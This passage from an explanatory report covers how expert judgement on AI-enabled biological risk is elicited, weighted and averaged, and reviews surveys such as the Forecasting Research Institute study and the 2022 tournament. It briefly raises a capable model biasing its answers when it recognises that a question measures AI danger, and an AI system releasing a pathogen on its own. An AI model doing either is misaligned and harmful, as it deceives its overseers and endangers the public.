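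Secrecy makes arguments about motive more common and more reasonable, because readers have to take somebody's word. When a campaign group publishes a calculation, anyone can check it, so it hardly matters who paid for it. But if the group says it has seen alarming evidence that it cannot share, readers have little to judge the claim by except the group's interests and past accuracy.

### The gain-of-function dispute

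Virologists and biosecurity specialists had reasons to distrust each other long before chatbots. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing their papers in full, and flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. Both papers came out in 2012, after revisions and many high-level meetings.

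Critics said that the scientists were creating the danger they claimed to be studying, and that publishing the sequences would make it much easier for somebody to build a harmful strain. Defenders answered that health authorities needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. By 2018, H5N1 had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections, though the true death rate is probably lower because mild cases are easy to miss. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the attackers. Publishing the results helps people who want to misuse the virus, but withholding them leaves the people watching for it less informed.

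The argument never really ended. The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, and President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025. Between the two pauses, COVID-19 set off a bitter dispute about whether it had started with a laboratory accident. Researchers have since surveyed specialists on that question.

Some biosecurity specialists think their own side has behaved badly. One told Franz and Alexanian that effective altruists in the field had never seriously weighed the benefits of gain-of-function research, and that people tended to decide on the conclusion first. This expert suspected that searching for new pandemic viruses in nature is a bad idea, but wanted colleagues to be more open to being wrong. Another had heard people complain that pathogen researchers would not engage with them, and said these were often the same people who talked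 about those researchers in extremely negative terms. In this expert's experience, researchers are usually enthusiastic when specialists approach them as collaborators, and those who refuse have often seen a real harm from caution that the specialists had missed.

This history probably affects how each side interprets claims about AI. A virologist who has spent years defending their research may see a warning about chatbots as one more attempt to restrict it. A biosecurity specialist may assume that a virologist who doubts the warning is protecting a grant. Kristian Andersen's objection to AI companies policing research partly continues the old dispute.

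### Ways to share more

Specialists can vary how much they share by audience instead of publishing everything or saying nothing. One expert on information hazards gives national security officials the factual detail, gives other biosecurity specialists a more general account of the risks, and may not mention misuse to the public. Lewis and colleagues advise people to plan what they will disclose before an experiment starts, because arguing about whether to suppress a finished paper draws attention to its contents.

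Anonymity protects experts' reputations and lets them criticise their funders and senior colleagues. Bostrom points out that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and another of the 80,000 Hours experts warned that talking about outlandish scenarios can damage a person's credibility. But readers have to trust the interviewer's word that anonymous speakers are experts, and they cannot check for conflicts of interest. 80,000 Hours also numbered its experts differently in each part of the series, so readers cannot tell whether the person who wants more openness is the same one who called ChatGPT uninteresting. An interviewer could reduce the problem by giving each speaker's profession, main source of funding and any experience of working with dangerous pathogens, if the field is large enough that these details would not identify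 them.

A meeting can go further, because the participants can question each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (January 2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable in Washington with more than 50 people from universities, industry and government. The summary does not attribute opinions to named people. It records that some participants thought chatbots were lowering barriers for many kinds of user, while others said that tacit knowledge and unreliable data made it hard to make confident claims about uplift. One participant complained that studies shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested AI models from 2022.

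Readers of such a summary learn which arguments specialists found worth making, but not how many people held each view or who they were. "Several" could mean three of the 50 participants or 20. The organisers also chose the guests and wrote the summary. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-organised and paid for the event. Its head of AI and national security wrote one of the three papers that participants received beforehand, but warned in it against both complacency and hyperbole. The organisers' role does not make the summary wrong, but readers would have learned more from a count of votes before and after the discussion.

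Some participants proposed making the main findings of future tests public and restricting the sensitive details to selected people. An expert can do something similar alone by publishing an estimate without the details behind it. Righetti's model, for example, gives the share of science graduates who could recreate a virus, and a reader does not need to know which virus or how. Other people can check the arithmetic, as with Sharkey's estimate of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes, and can enter their own numbers, but they cannot check why the expert chose 1% rather than 0.1%. The expert can help by adding a range, explaining whether the number comes from public evidence, secret evidence or personal experience, and saying what result would change the estimate. Even estimates can be attention hazards if they rank possible methods of attack, so a total for all methods is safer to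 publish than a separate figure for each.

Tiered access also lets some people check the details. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and several partners reported in the journal Science that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that DNA sellers' screening software sometimes missed. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to improve it. Their paper describes the problem and the results, but they gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that reviews each request and asks for more from applicants who want the more hazardous material.

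This could avoid much of what went wrong with the botulinum toxin, because scientists who doubt the result can apply for the evidence. Most readers still cannot repeat the analysis and have to trust the non-profit to admit critics as readily as allies. They could better judge whether it does if it published how many requests it received, how many it refused, and why.

Tiered access works only for people who know where to take their information. One expert with a government job told 80,000 Hours that officials can pass a sensitive finding to somebody able to act on it, but academics who discover a serious weakness often have no safe way to report it. The expert wanted academics to have guidelines and a proper reporting channel. Without a channel, an academic has to choose between silence and publication, often alone, and that is when the unilateralist's curse is most harmful.

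## How can expert judgement be collected, combined and weighted?

Experts who cannot safely explain their views can often still give a numerical estimate. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting these estimates from several people and combining them. It is well established in fields where officials have to act before anyone can measure what they need to know. For example, scientists used a version of it to advise on the volcanic eruption that began on the island of Montserrat in 1995.

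### Interviews, Delphi and IDEA

Olvera and 80,000 Hours gathered their material through open interviews. These suit the early stages of a debate, when nobody is sure which questions matter. They also let the interviewer follow up, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did with the Russian weapons scientist. But each interviewee answers slightly different questions, so the answers can't be tallied.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions privately and give their reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and asks whether they want to revise their own. This continues until the answers stop changing much. Nobody knows which argument came from the most senior person, which is useful in a field where junior people tend to defer. However, experts may move towards the middle just because it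 is the middle, so a narrower spread in the last round does not prove that anyone has learned anything. It helps to ask those who changed their answers which argument persuaded them.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified form of Delphi. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which experts first make their own estimates, then discuss them as a group and can revise them, and the analyst combines the revised estimates. The experts do not have to agree at the end. The discussion often reveals that two people have understood a question differently, which they might never discover in an anonymous exchange.

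Each question in the IDEA protocol has four parts. An expert estimating what share of science graduates could complete a laboratory task, for example, would give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between those limits. Experts usually give the limits first, so that they consider why the answer might be low or high before making a best guess.

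Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 5%, with a range of 2% to 10% and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 0.5% to 12.5%. For rare events, this method can give impossible limits. If the best guess is 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1% and 50% confidence, the new lower limit is about −0.06%. Analysts can cut the range off at zero, but it makes more sense to ask how many times too high or too low the best guess might be.

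### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that a specified event happens. It can reveal disagreements that an ordinary forecast hides. Imagine two specialists who both put next year's risk of a deliberate epidemic at 0.46%. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will enable novices to do difficult laboratory work, and that the risk would then be 0.5%. The second puts that chance at only 10%, but thinks the risk would then be 3.7%. Both think the risk would otherwise be 0.1%. A survey of overall risk alone would show them in agreement, but if AI did enable novices to do this work, the second specialist's estimate of the risk would be more than seven times the first's.

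Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, use conditional questions to connect test results with risk. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one an LLM can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that LLM would be to complete a particular step. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The answers give a rough curve of the attacker's chance of success against task difficulty, which an analyst can use to estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

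Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless the condition comes true. Experts may also make different assumptions about what else would change if it did. For example, if AI makes novices much better at laboratory work, it has probably also made vaccine developers faster, but some experts may not take this into account. Question writers should therefore specify what to assume about defences.

Breaking a risk into smaller steps has a similar drawback. Murray and colleagues find that narrow questions are easier to answer, but that experts may imagine different ways of carrying out each step. The combined estimate might then apply to an attack that none of them had in mind.

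### Cooke's classical model

None of these methods determines whether some experts should count for more than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed his classical model in the 1980s to settle this by testing the experts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describe how it works.

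The analyst begins by writing seed questions, typically about ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. One panel on food-borne illness at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

Experts give three numbers for every seed question and every question of interest. They think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run.

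The calibration score measures how closely an expert's results match those percentages. If there are *N* seed questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that fell into bin *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates:

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

A larger *T* means a worse match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose Anna's four bins contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of ten true answers. Her *T* is about 1.5 and her calibration score is 0.68. Ben's bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that he was 90% sure of, so his *T* is about 15 and his score is 0.002.

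Calibration alone would reward people who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that includes the true answer and every expert's numbers, and extends it by 10% at each end. If bin *k* covers a fraction *r*ₖ of this range, the expert's information score for the question is:

*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and one who concentrates it in a small part scores higher. The analyst averages the scores across the seed questions.

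Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. If Anna's information score is 1 and Ben's is 2 because his ranges are narrower, their products are 0.68 and about 0.004. Without a cut-off, Anna would still get more than 99% of the weight, because Ben is wrong so often.

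The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the limits of their ranges instead is a mistake. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In the *Salmonella* example, the average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200, with or without performance weights.

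### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies carried out since 2006, which involved 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that they would fail a standard statistical test. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) use the same studies to show that the true answers fell at the extremes of the experts' ranges far too often, which suggests that many ranges were too narrow.

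Some earlier comparisons tested the weights on the same seed questions used to calculate them, which favours Cooke's method, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. Cooke and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the weights from 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, but performance weights gave more informative ranges. This is good evidence, though it comes from supporters of Cooke's method and uses that method's own scoring formula.

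The gain in simple accuracy is more modest. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting brought predictions 65% closer to the truth than a plain average of the experts' middle estimates, meaning that the plain average's typical error was 1.65 times as large. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by about 39%. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights achieved most of this reduction. The plain average's error was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight combination, which therefore had only about 13% more error than performance weighting (1.65/1.46 ≈ 1.13). Most of the benefit came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their whole distributions, which any panel can do without seed questions.

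Results elsewhere are mixed. For forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States, *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that performance weights sometimes improved and sometimes worsened the combined forecasts of human panels, depending on how the analysts filled in missing forecasts. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which concerns inflation forecasts, describes equal weighting as hard to beat in practice.

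Weights based on a few questions can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 20 ice-sheet experts who answered 16 seed questions. When the analysts recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions, seven experts had all the weight on some sets and none on others. Nane and Cooke found that in this panel the choice of question explained about 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' ranges, while the choice of expert explained less than 2%.

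Calleo points out that the calibration score also assumes the seed questions are independent. If they all concern one unusually violent year, every expert may miss in the same direction and look badly calibrated because of a single surprise. In his simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. He also reanalysed two panels on subjects close to biosecurity. In a study of political violence, 21 seed questions held only as much information as about 11 independent ones. In a study of terrorism and conflict, 18 held as much as about 13. All 15 experts on political violence had calibration scores below 0.001, and one of them received 98% of the weight. Allowing for the dependence raised the scores, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated. Organisers of biosecurity panels should therefore not assume that security specialists are well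 calibrated.

### Seed questions for rare biological events

A panel cannot use seed questions about past AI-enabled epidemics, because there have been none, but it could use questions about parts of the problem. Similarly, no country had left the European Union in circumstances comparable to Brexit, so *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used seed questions about past changes in food prices.

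For laboratory skill, analysts could ask about the results of finished but unpublished trials, such as how many novices completed a harmless task. For the spread of disease, they could base questions on unpublished surveillance data or past outbreaks that few people remember. For intent, they could ask how many people a country prosecuted for seeking toxins in a given period. For AI progress, they could ask what a new model will score on a test next month. Analysts can check the answers to all of these questions, and none requires dangerous detail.

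Skill at one of these subjects may not transfer to another. A virologist might do well on the laboratory questions and badly on the ones about prosecutions, so a single weight for the whole problem would be misleading. In a model like Righetti's, which multiplies several factors, it would be better to weight experts separately for each factor. That requires more questions, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that extra questions give better estimates of experts' skill but take up more of their time. Ten questions about the same trial would not help much, because one surprising result would probably affect how well experts did on all ten.

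Seed questions also cannot test whether someone is good at estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated events whose real chances are near zero. It would take about 300 events, none of which happened, to show with 95% confidence that the expert's figure was too high. For forecasts of 0.1%, it would take about 3,000. Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions therefore assumes that people who are well calibrated about common events are also well calibrated about very rare ones. If an organiser has no relevant record of the experts' performance, the sensible default is to weight everyone equally, which *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) calls the principle of indifference.

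### Five forecasts and three averages

Even with equal weights, an analyst must choose a kind of average. Suppose five specialists put the annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%.

| Method | Result | Result if the highest forecast were 20% | Result if the lowest forecast were 0.00005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle forecast) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.24% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
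| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

An official who has decided to act if the risk is above 1% would act on the arithmetic mean but not on the other two, so the choice of method could determine the policy.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the five specialists is roughly right and nobody knows which. Each forecast then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, and the average is the overall probability. The mean is also the right basis for calculating expected deaths. But about 88% of the result comes from the person who said 10%, so the analyst should check that person's reasoning carefully.

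The geometric mean is easier to defend if all five forecasters are interpreting similar evidence and each forecast is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It treats the gap between 0.005% and 0.05% as equal to the gap between 1% and 10%. But very low forecasts can have a large effect on the result, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero.

The median is useful when some answers may be mistakes, as Righetti suspected of the highest estimates of attempted attacks, or when people may be exaggerating to influence the result. But it can hide a well-founded warning, because the median would be 0.3% even if the most worried specialist had said 90%.

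Specialists on AI and biology disagree about what holds attackers back, so the differences between their forecasts are not just random errors in reading the same evidence. For a decision about safeguards, the arithmetic mean therefore seems the best of the three, if the highest forecast holds up under questioning. Publishing all five forecasts is still better, because readers can then see how much the mean depends on one person.

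The order of the calculation also affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks that 100,000 people are capable of an attack and that each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year. Another thinks that only 1,000 are capable, but that each has a one-in-100,000 chance. Both expect 0.01 attempts a year. If an analyst averages the numbers of people and the chances separately and then multiplies the averages, the result is about 0.26 attempts a year, roughly 25 times either expert's estimate. Murray and colleagues avoid this by calculating the risk from each expert's own factors before combining the results.

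Tiny probabilities are hard to elicit. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.01% and 0.001%, and they almost never get feedback that would teach them. Some round anything very unlikely to 1% or to zero, and it is easy to type 0.1 when one means 0.1%. Ordinary scoring rules give experts little incentive to be careful. The Brier score, a common one, is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If the event does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.001% receive scores that differ by only about 0.0001, even though one forecast is a thousand times the other. It can help to ask for "one in how many", or to have experts compare the event with rare events whose frequency they know.

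### Who is on the panel

No method of averaging can correct for people who never took part. If 45 of the 100 specialists in a field think a risk is 1% and 55 think it is 0.01%, the median view is 0.01%. But if 60% of the more worried group answer a survey and only 20% of the others do, the survey will get 27 answers of 1% and 11 of 0.01%. Its median will be 1%, a hundred times higher than the median for the whole field.

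The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Government analysts with access to secret evidence and company staff who have seen unpublished tests may have to decline. Virologists who expect the organisers to use their answers to restrict research also have a reason to decline. Organisers should therefore publish how many people they invited from each profession and how many accepted, and ask those who decline for a one-line reason. Cooke and colleagues prefer to select a panel and then interview its members individually or bring them together under supervision. They advise against posting a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply.

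Adding experts to a panel also helps less when they rely on the same sources. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *ρ*, the average of their judgements is only as reliable as the average from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. A panel can do better by including people who have seen different evidence, even if some of them are individually less impressive.

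Experts could instead weight each other's judgements. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) surveys formal models of group judgement, including some in which members revise their beliefs according to how much they respect one another. This could work well if people respect colleagues for being accurate, but not if they defer to seniority.

### Goldman's tests for an outsider

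Most readers cannot test experts themselves, so they have to use other evidence to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001): the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson often cannot judge whether an argument's premises are true, but can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections. Goldman warned that this test might only show who is better at debating. The test is even weaker in biosecurity, because an expert may have a good answer that would be dangerous to publish.

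Goldman also explained why counting the experts who agree can mislead. If a follower would repeat a leader's opinion whether it was true or false, the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Further experts add support only if they reached their view at least partly by themselves. An outsider could ask each expert what evidence they have examined personally.

Degrees, posts and prizes show that someone is competent in a field, but that field may not be the one in dispute. Cooke writes in Resources that how well experts forecast does not correlate with their citations or status. Knowing experts' interests is not much more help in this debate, since every side has them.

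Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust, because someone who could not have predicted an eclipse can still see whether it happens. There are no AI-enabled epidemics to check predictions against, but experts also make checkable predictions about tests and trials, such as that AI would not match top virology teams until after 2030.

Which forecaster looks better can depend on how their track records are scored. Nane and Cooke compare two imaginary forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. When the first says 45%, it rains on 45% of those days, and the first forecaster's other percentages are just as accurate. When the second says 45%, it rains on only 1% of days, and when the second says 55%, it rains on 99%. The second gets the better Brier score for separating wet days from dry ones much better. That would help someone deciding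 whether to carry an umbrella, but anyone who wants to know whether the risk of an epidemic is 0.1% or 1% needs a forecaster whose percentages match how often events happen.

### AI risk modelling and simulated experts

Efforts to estimate the risks of AI have recently begun to use Delphi-style panels. Murray and colleagues designed their method for several dangers, including biological weapons, but have tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks. In one check, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified, along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was not just approving whatever he read, although the check involved only one expert. A panel on biological risk could easily repeat this check.

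Eliciting estimates for a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and Murray and colleagues expect that even fewer people understand both AI and biology than understand both AI and cybersecurity. They therefore also tried simulating experts with an LLM. They wrote profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, asked the LLM to answer as each of them, and averaged the results. The simulated estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system could solve, as they should. They also resembled the answers of one of two groups of human experts, but the human experts disagreed with each other.

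*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the idea. Some worried that it was new and unproven, but there was also strong interest in testing it because human experts are scarce and expensive. The paper, which Murray co-wrote, gives several reasons for caution. LLMs tend to do better on subjects that are common in their training data, which AI-enabled epidemics are not. Policymakers may not accept their estimates as legitimate. Using an AI model to estimate the danger of AI models is also circular, especially if a more capable model could recognise the purpose of the question and bias its answer.

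Five profiles of the same LLM are also unlikely to produce five independent opinions, because they share the same training. Their errors are probably highly correlated, so their agreement may be little more informative than a single answer. It would be premature to count simulated experts as members of a panel on biological risk, but they could help to find badly worded questions or suggest considerations that a human panel has missed.

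Cooke's seed questions would be a good way to test LLMs. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used his method to weight a panel of different LLMs on a standard set of exam questions. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with 50. Exam questions have settled answers that may appear in a model's training data, so this does not show that LLMs can estimate the chance of an epidemic. Questions about unpublished laboratory results would be a harder test, and human experts could answer the same questions.

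## What have surveys of experts found?

So far, researchers have relied on human panels to estimate biological risk, and the most detailed estimates of AI's effect come from a single study. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if LLMs reached various levels of ability or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

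The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* drew its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research, a combination probably rare in either field. People who attend such workshops may also take the danger more seriously than most biologists do.

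### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Strangely, the experts were at least as worried by the test result as by the influenza scenario, in which far more people would actually be able to make a virus. The gap between 1.5% for the test result and 1.25% for the influenza scenario may be noise. But even 1.25% is only about four times the starting figure, although the number of people able to make a virus would have risen much more than fourfold. The median expert must therefore have thought that something other than ability holds most people back, such as a lack of intent, or that ordinary influenza would rarely kill 100,000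 people.

The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the median, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. With 46 people, a standard interval runs from about the 16th-lowest answer to the 31st. The 15 lowest answers could all be zero and the 15 highest could all be 50% without changing the interval.

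The experts could also raise their estimate to 1.5% without thinking that passing a test would cause epidemics. If AI passed the test by early 2026, the deadline in the question, then AI was advancing faster than most participants expected and would probably be better at many other things by 2028. Training a model to fail the test would therefore not bring the risk back to 0.3%.

A person's overall estimate should be the average of their estimates with and without the test result, weighted by how likely they think the result is. If *p* is the chance that AI passes in time and *x* is the risk if it does not, then:

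0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *x*

Since *x* cannot be negative, *p* cannot be more than 20%. Medians need not satisfy this equation, because the middle answers to two questions may come from different people. But the result is consistent with most participants not expecting AI to match the top team until after 2030.

### The forecast that was already wrong

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* described the 46 experts' missed forecast, but the superforecasters also got the timing wrong. Their record in geopolitical tournaments evidently did not help them predict progress in AI.

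By the experts' own reasoning, their 0.3% estimate was therefore out of date almost as soon as they gave it. It assumed a world in which AI had probably not passed the test, so it doesn't represent their view of today's risk. A government that planned to have safeguards ready by 2030 would have been about five years late.

The real risk is not necessarily 1.5%. Participants who expected AI to pass in the 2030s may have imagined a much more capable system than o3, with better judgement and perhaps some control over laboratory equipment. If so, they might reasonably lower their estimate after seeing which model passed. But people can explain away almost any result this way, so it would have been useful to ask them in advance what else they assumed the model could do. The institute later questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in connection with the laboratory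 trial on novices.

The experts' wrong prediction of when AI would pass the test is weaker evidence against the rest of the study. That prediction required knowledge of AI, but predicting what criminals could do with such a system requires knowledge of laboratories and attackers, which many of these experts had.

### What the safeguards would have to include

In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if both sets of safeguards were in place, which would remove about 90% of the increase due to AI. Under the first set, major economies would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Under the second, AI companies would protect the most advanced models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and would have to keep the models' weights private.

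The institute's list of key findings includes screening and protection against jailbreaking but omits the condition that model weights stay private. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its protections, as Guerra's team at RAND did. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply if some companies protect their own products while others release equally capable models for anyone to download.

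### The 2022 tournament

The institute had also asked about biological risk in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers made forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade each other and then forecast again.

Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and that eight of them were graduate students. Just seven completed the final survey. The institute had recruited some experts through organisations concerned with human extinction, and Williams warns that they do not represent the field. The table shows the median forecasts for the period to 2100.

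| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |
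| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity differ by a factor of less than four, but their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of 100. Dividing each group's extinction median by its median for the smaller catastrophe shows roughly how often the group expects such a catastrophe to end in extinction, which is about one time in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether anyone would survive.

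The superforecasters and experts did not move closer together on the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters had cut their estimate by roughly a factor of ten, while the experts had slightly raised theirs. The institute had kept the questions about extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity out of the debate because of information hazards. It asked them only in surveys before and after, without collecting written reasons, so nobody can check which arguments led people to their answers.

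The experts' answers about particular routes to disaster are hard to reconcile with their overall forecasts. They expected 3.4 uses of biological weapons by 2050 that killed at least 1,000 people, while the superforecasters expected two. For attacks killing at least 100,000, the experts' median forecast was zero, while the superforecasters' medians for attacks by states and by other groups added up to about 0.19. Yet the experts also gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people.

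Williams suggests that some people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. They may also have considered routes that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. The different end dates could explain part of the gap, since technology may be much more dangerous after 2050. With so few experts, one or two unusual answers could also have moved a median a long way.

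Forecasters disagreed about how often such events had happened in the past. Some wanted to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons, which usually gave a base rate of zero. Others wanted to include attempts, suspected attacks, or cases in which somebody would probably have used a weapon if they could have obtained one. Many doubted that biological weapons have much strategic value, for the same reasons as Olvera's interviewees, but others pointed out that a state without nuclear weapons might want biological ones as a deterrent.

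*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses these forecasts as the "gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophe. It describes the tournament as having 170 participants, half of them experts, which could easily lead a reader to imagine 85 specialists in biology. The forecasts may still be the best available at the time, but they can't support precise calculations.

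### Biologists, security experts and AI specialists

Surveys had shown wide disagreement about biological weapons long before LLMs. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used the Delphi method to question 59 experts about who might carry out a biological attack, what they might use and whether intelligence agencies would see it coming. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that the answers varied widely, and that participants trained in biological science often thought an attack less likely than the others did. Participants over 50 thought an attack more likely than younger participants did.

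The difference between professions is consistent with people judging the danger by the part of it they know. The difference between generations is harder to explain. Older participants may have remembered the Soviet programme, or more of them may have worked in security. With only 59 participants, the effects of age and profession would be hard to separate.

Ten years earlier, the American senator Richard Lugar had surveyed experts on security policy. On average, they estimated a 32.6% chance of a biological attack within a decade, according to a passage quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024). They gave 29.2% for a nuclear attack and 40% for a radiological one. No nuclear attack or mass-casualty biological attack occurred in those ten years, but this is weak evidence against the forecasts, because an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen. It is also unclear what would have counted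 as a biological attack. Posting a little ricin to a politician arguably qualifies, so a respondent could have given a high number without expecting many deaths.

The most widely reported recent figures come from a survey of AI specialists. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 people from 37 countries about 24 dangers AI might pose between 2025 and 2030, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (June 2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the panel as AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists.

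Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the panel saw a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. According to the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria's Arabic version of another Axios column, the estimates were 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm if people try to reduce the risks, and more than 20% for each if they don't.

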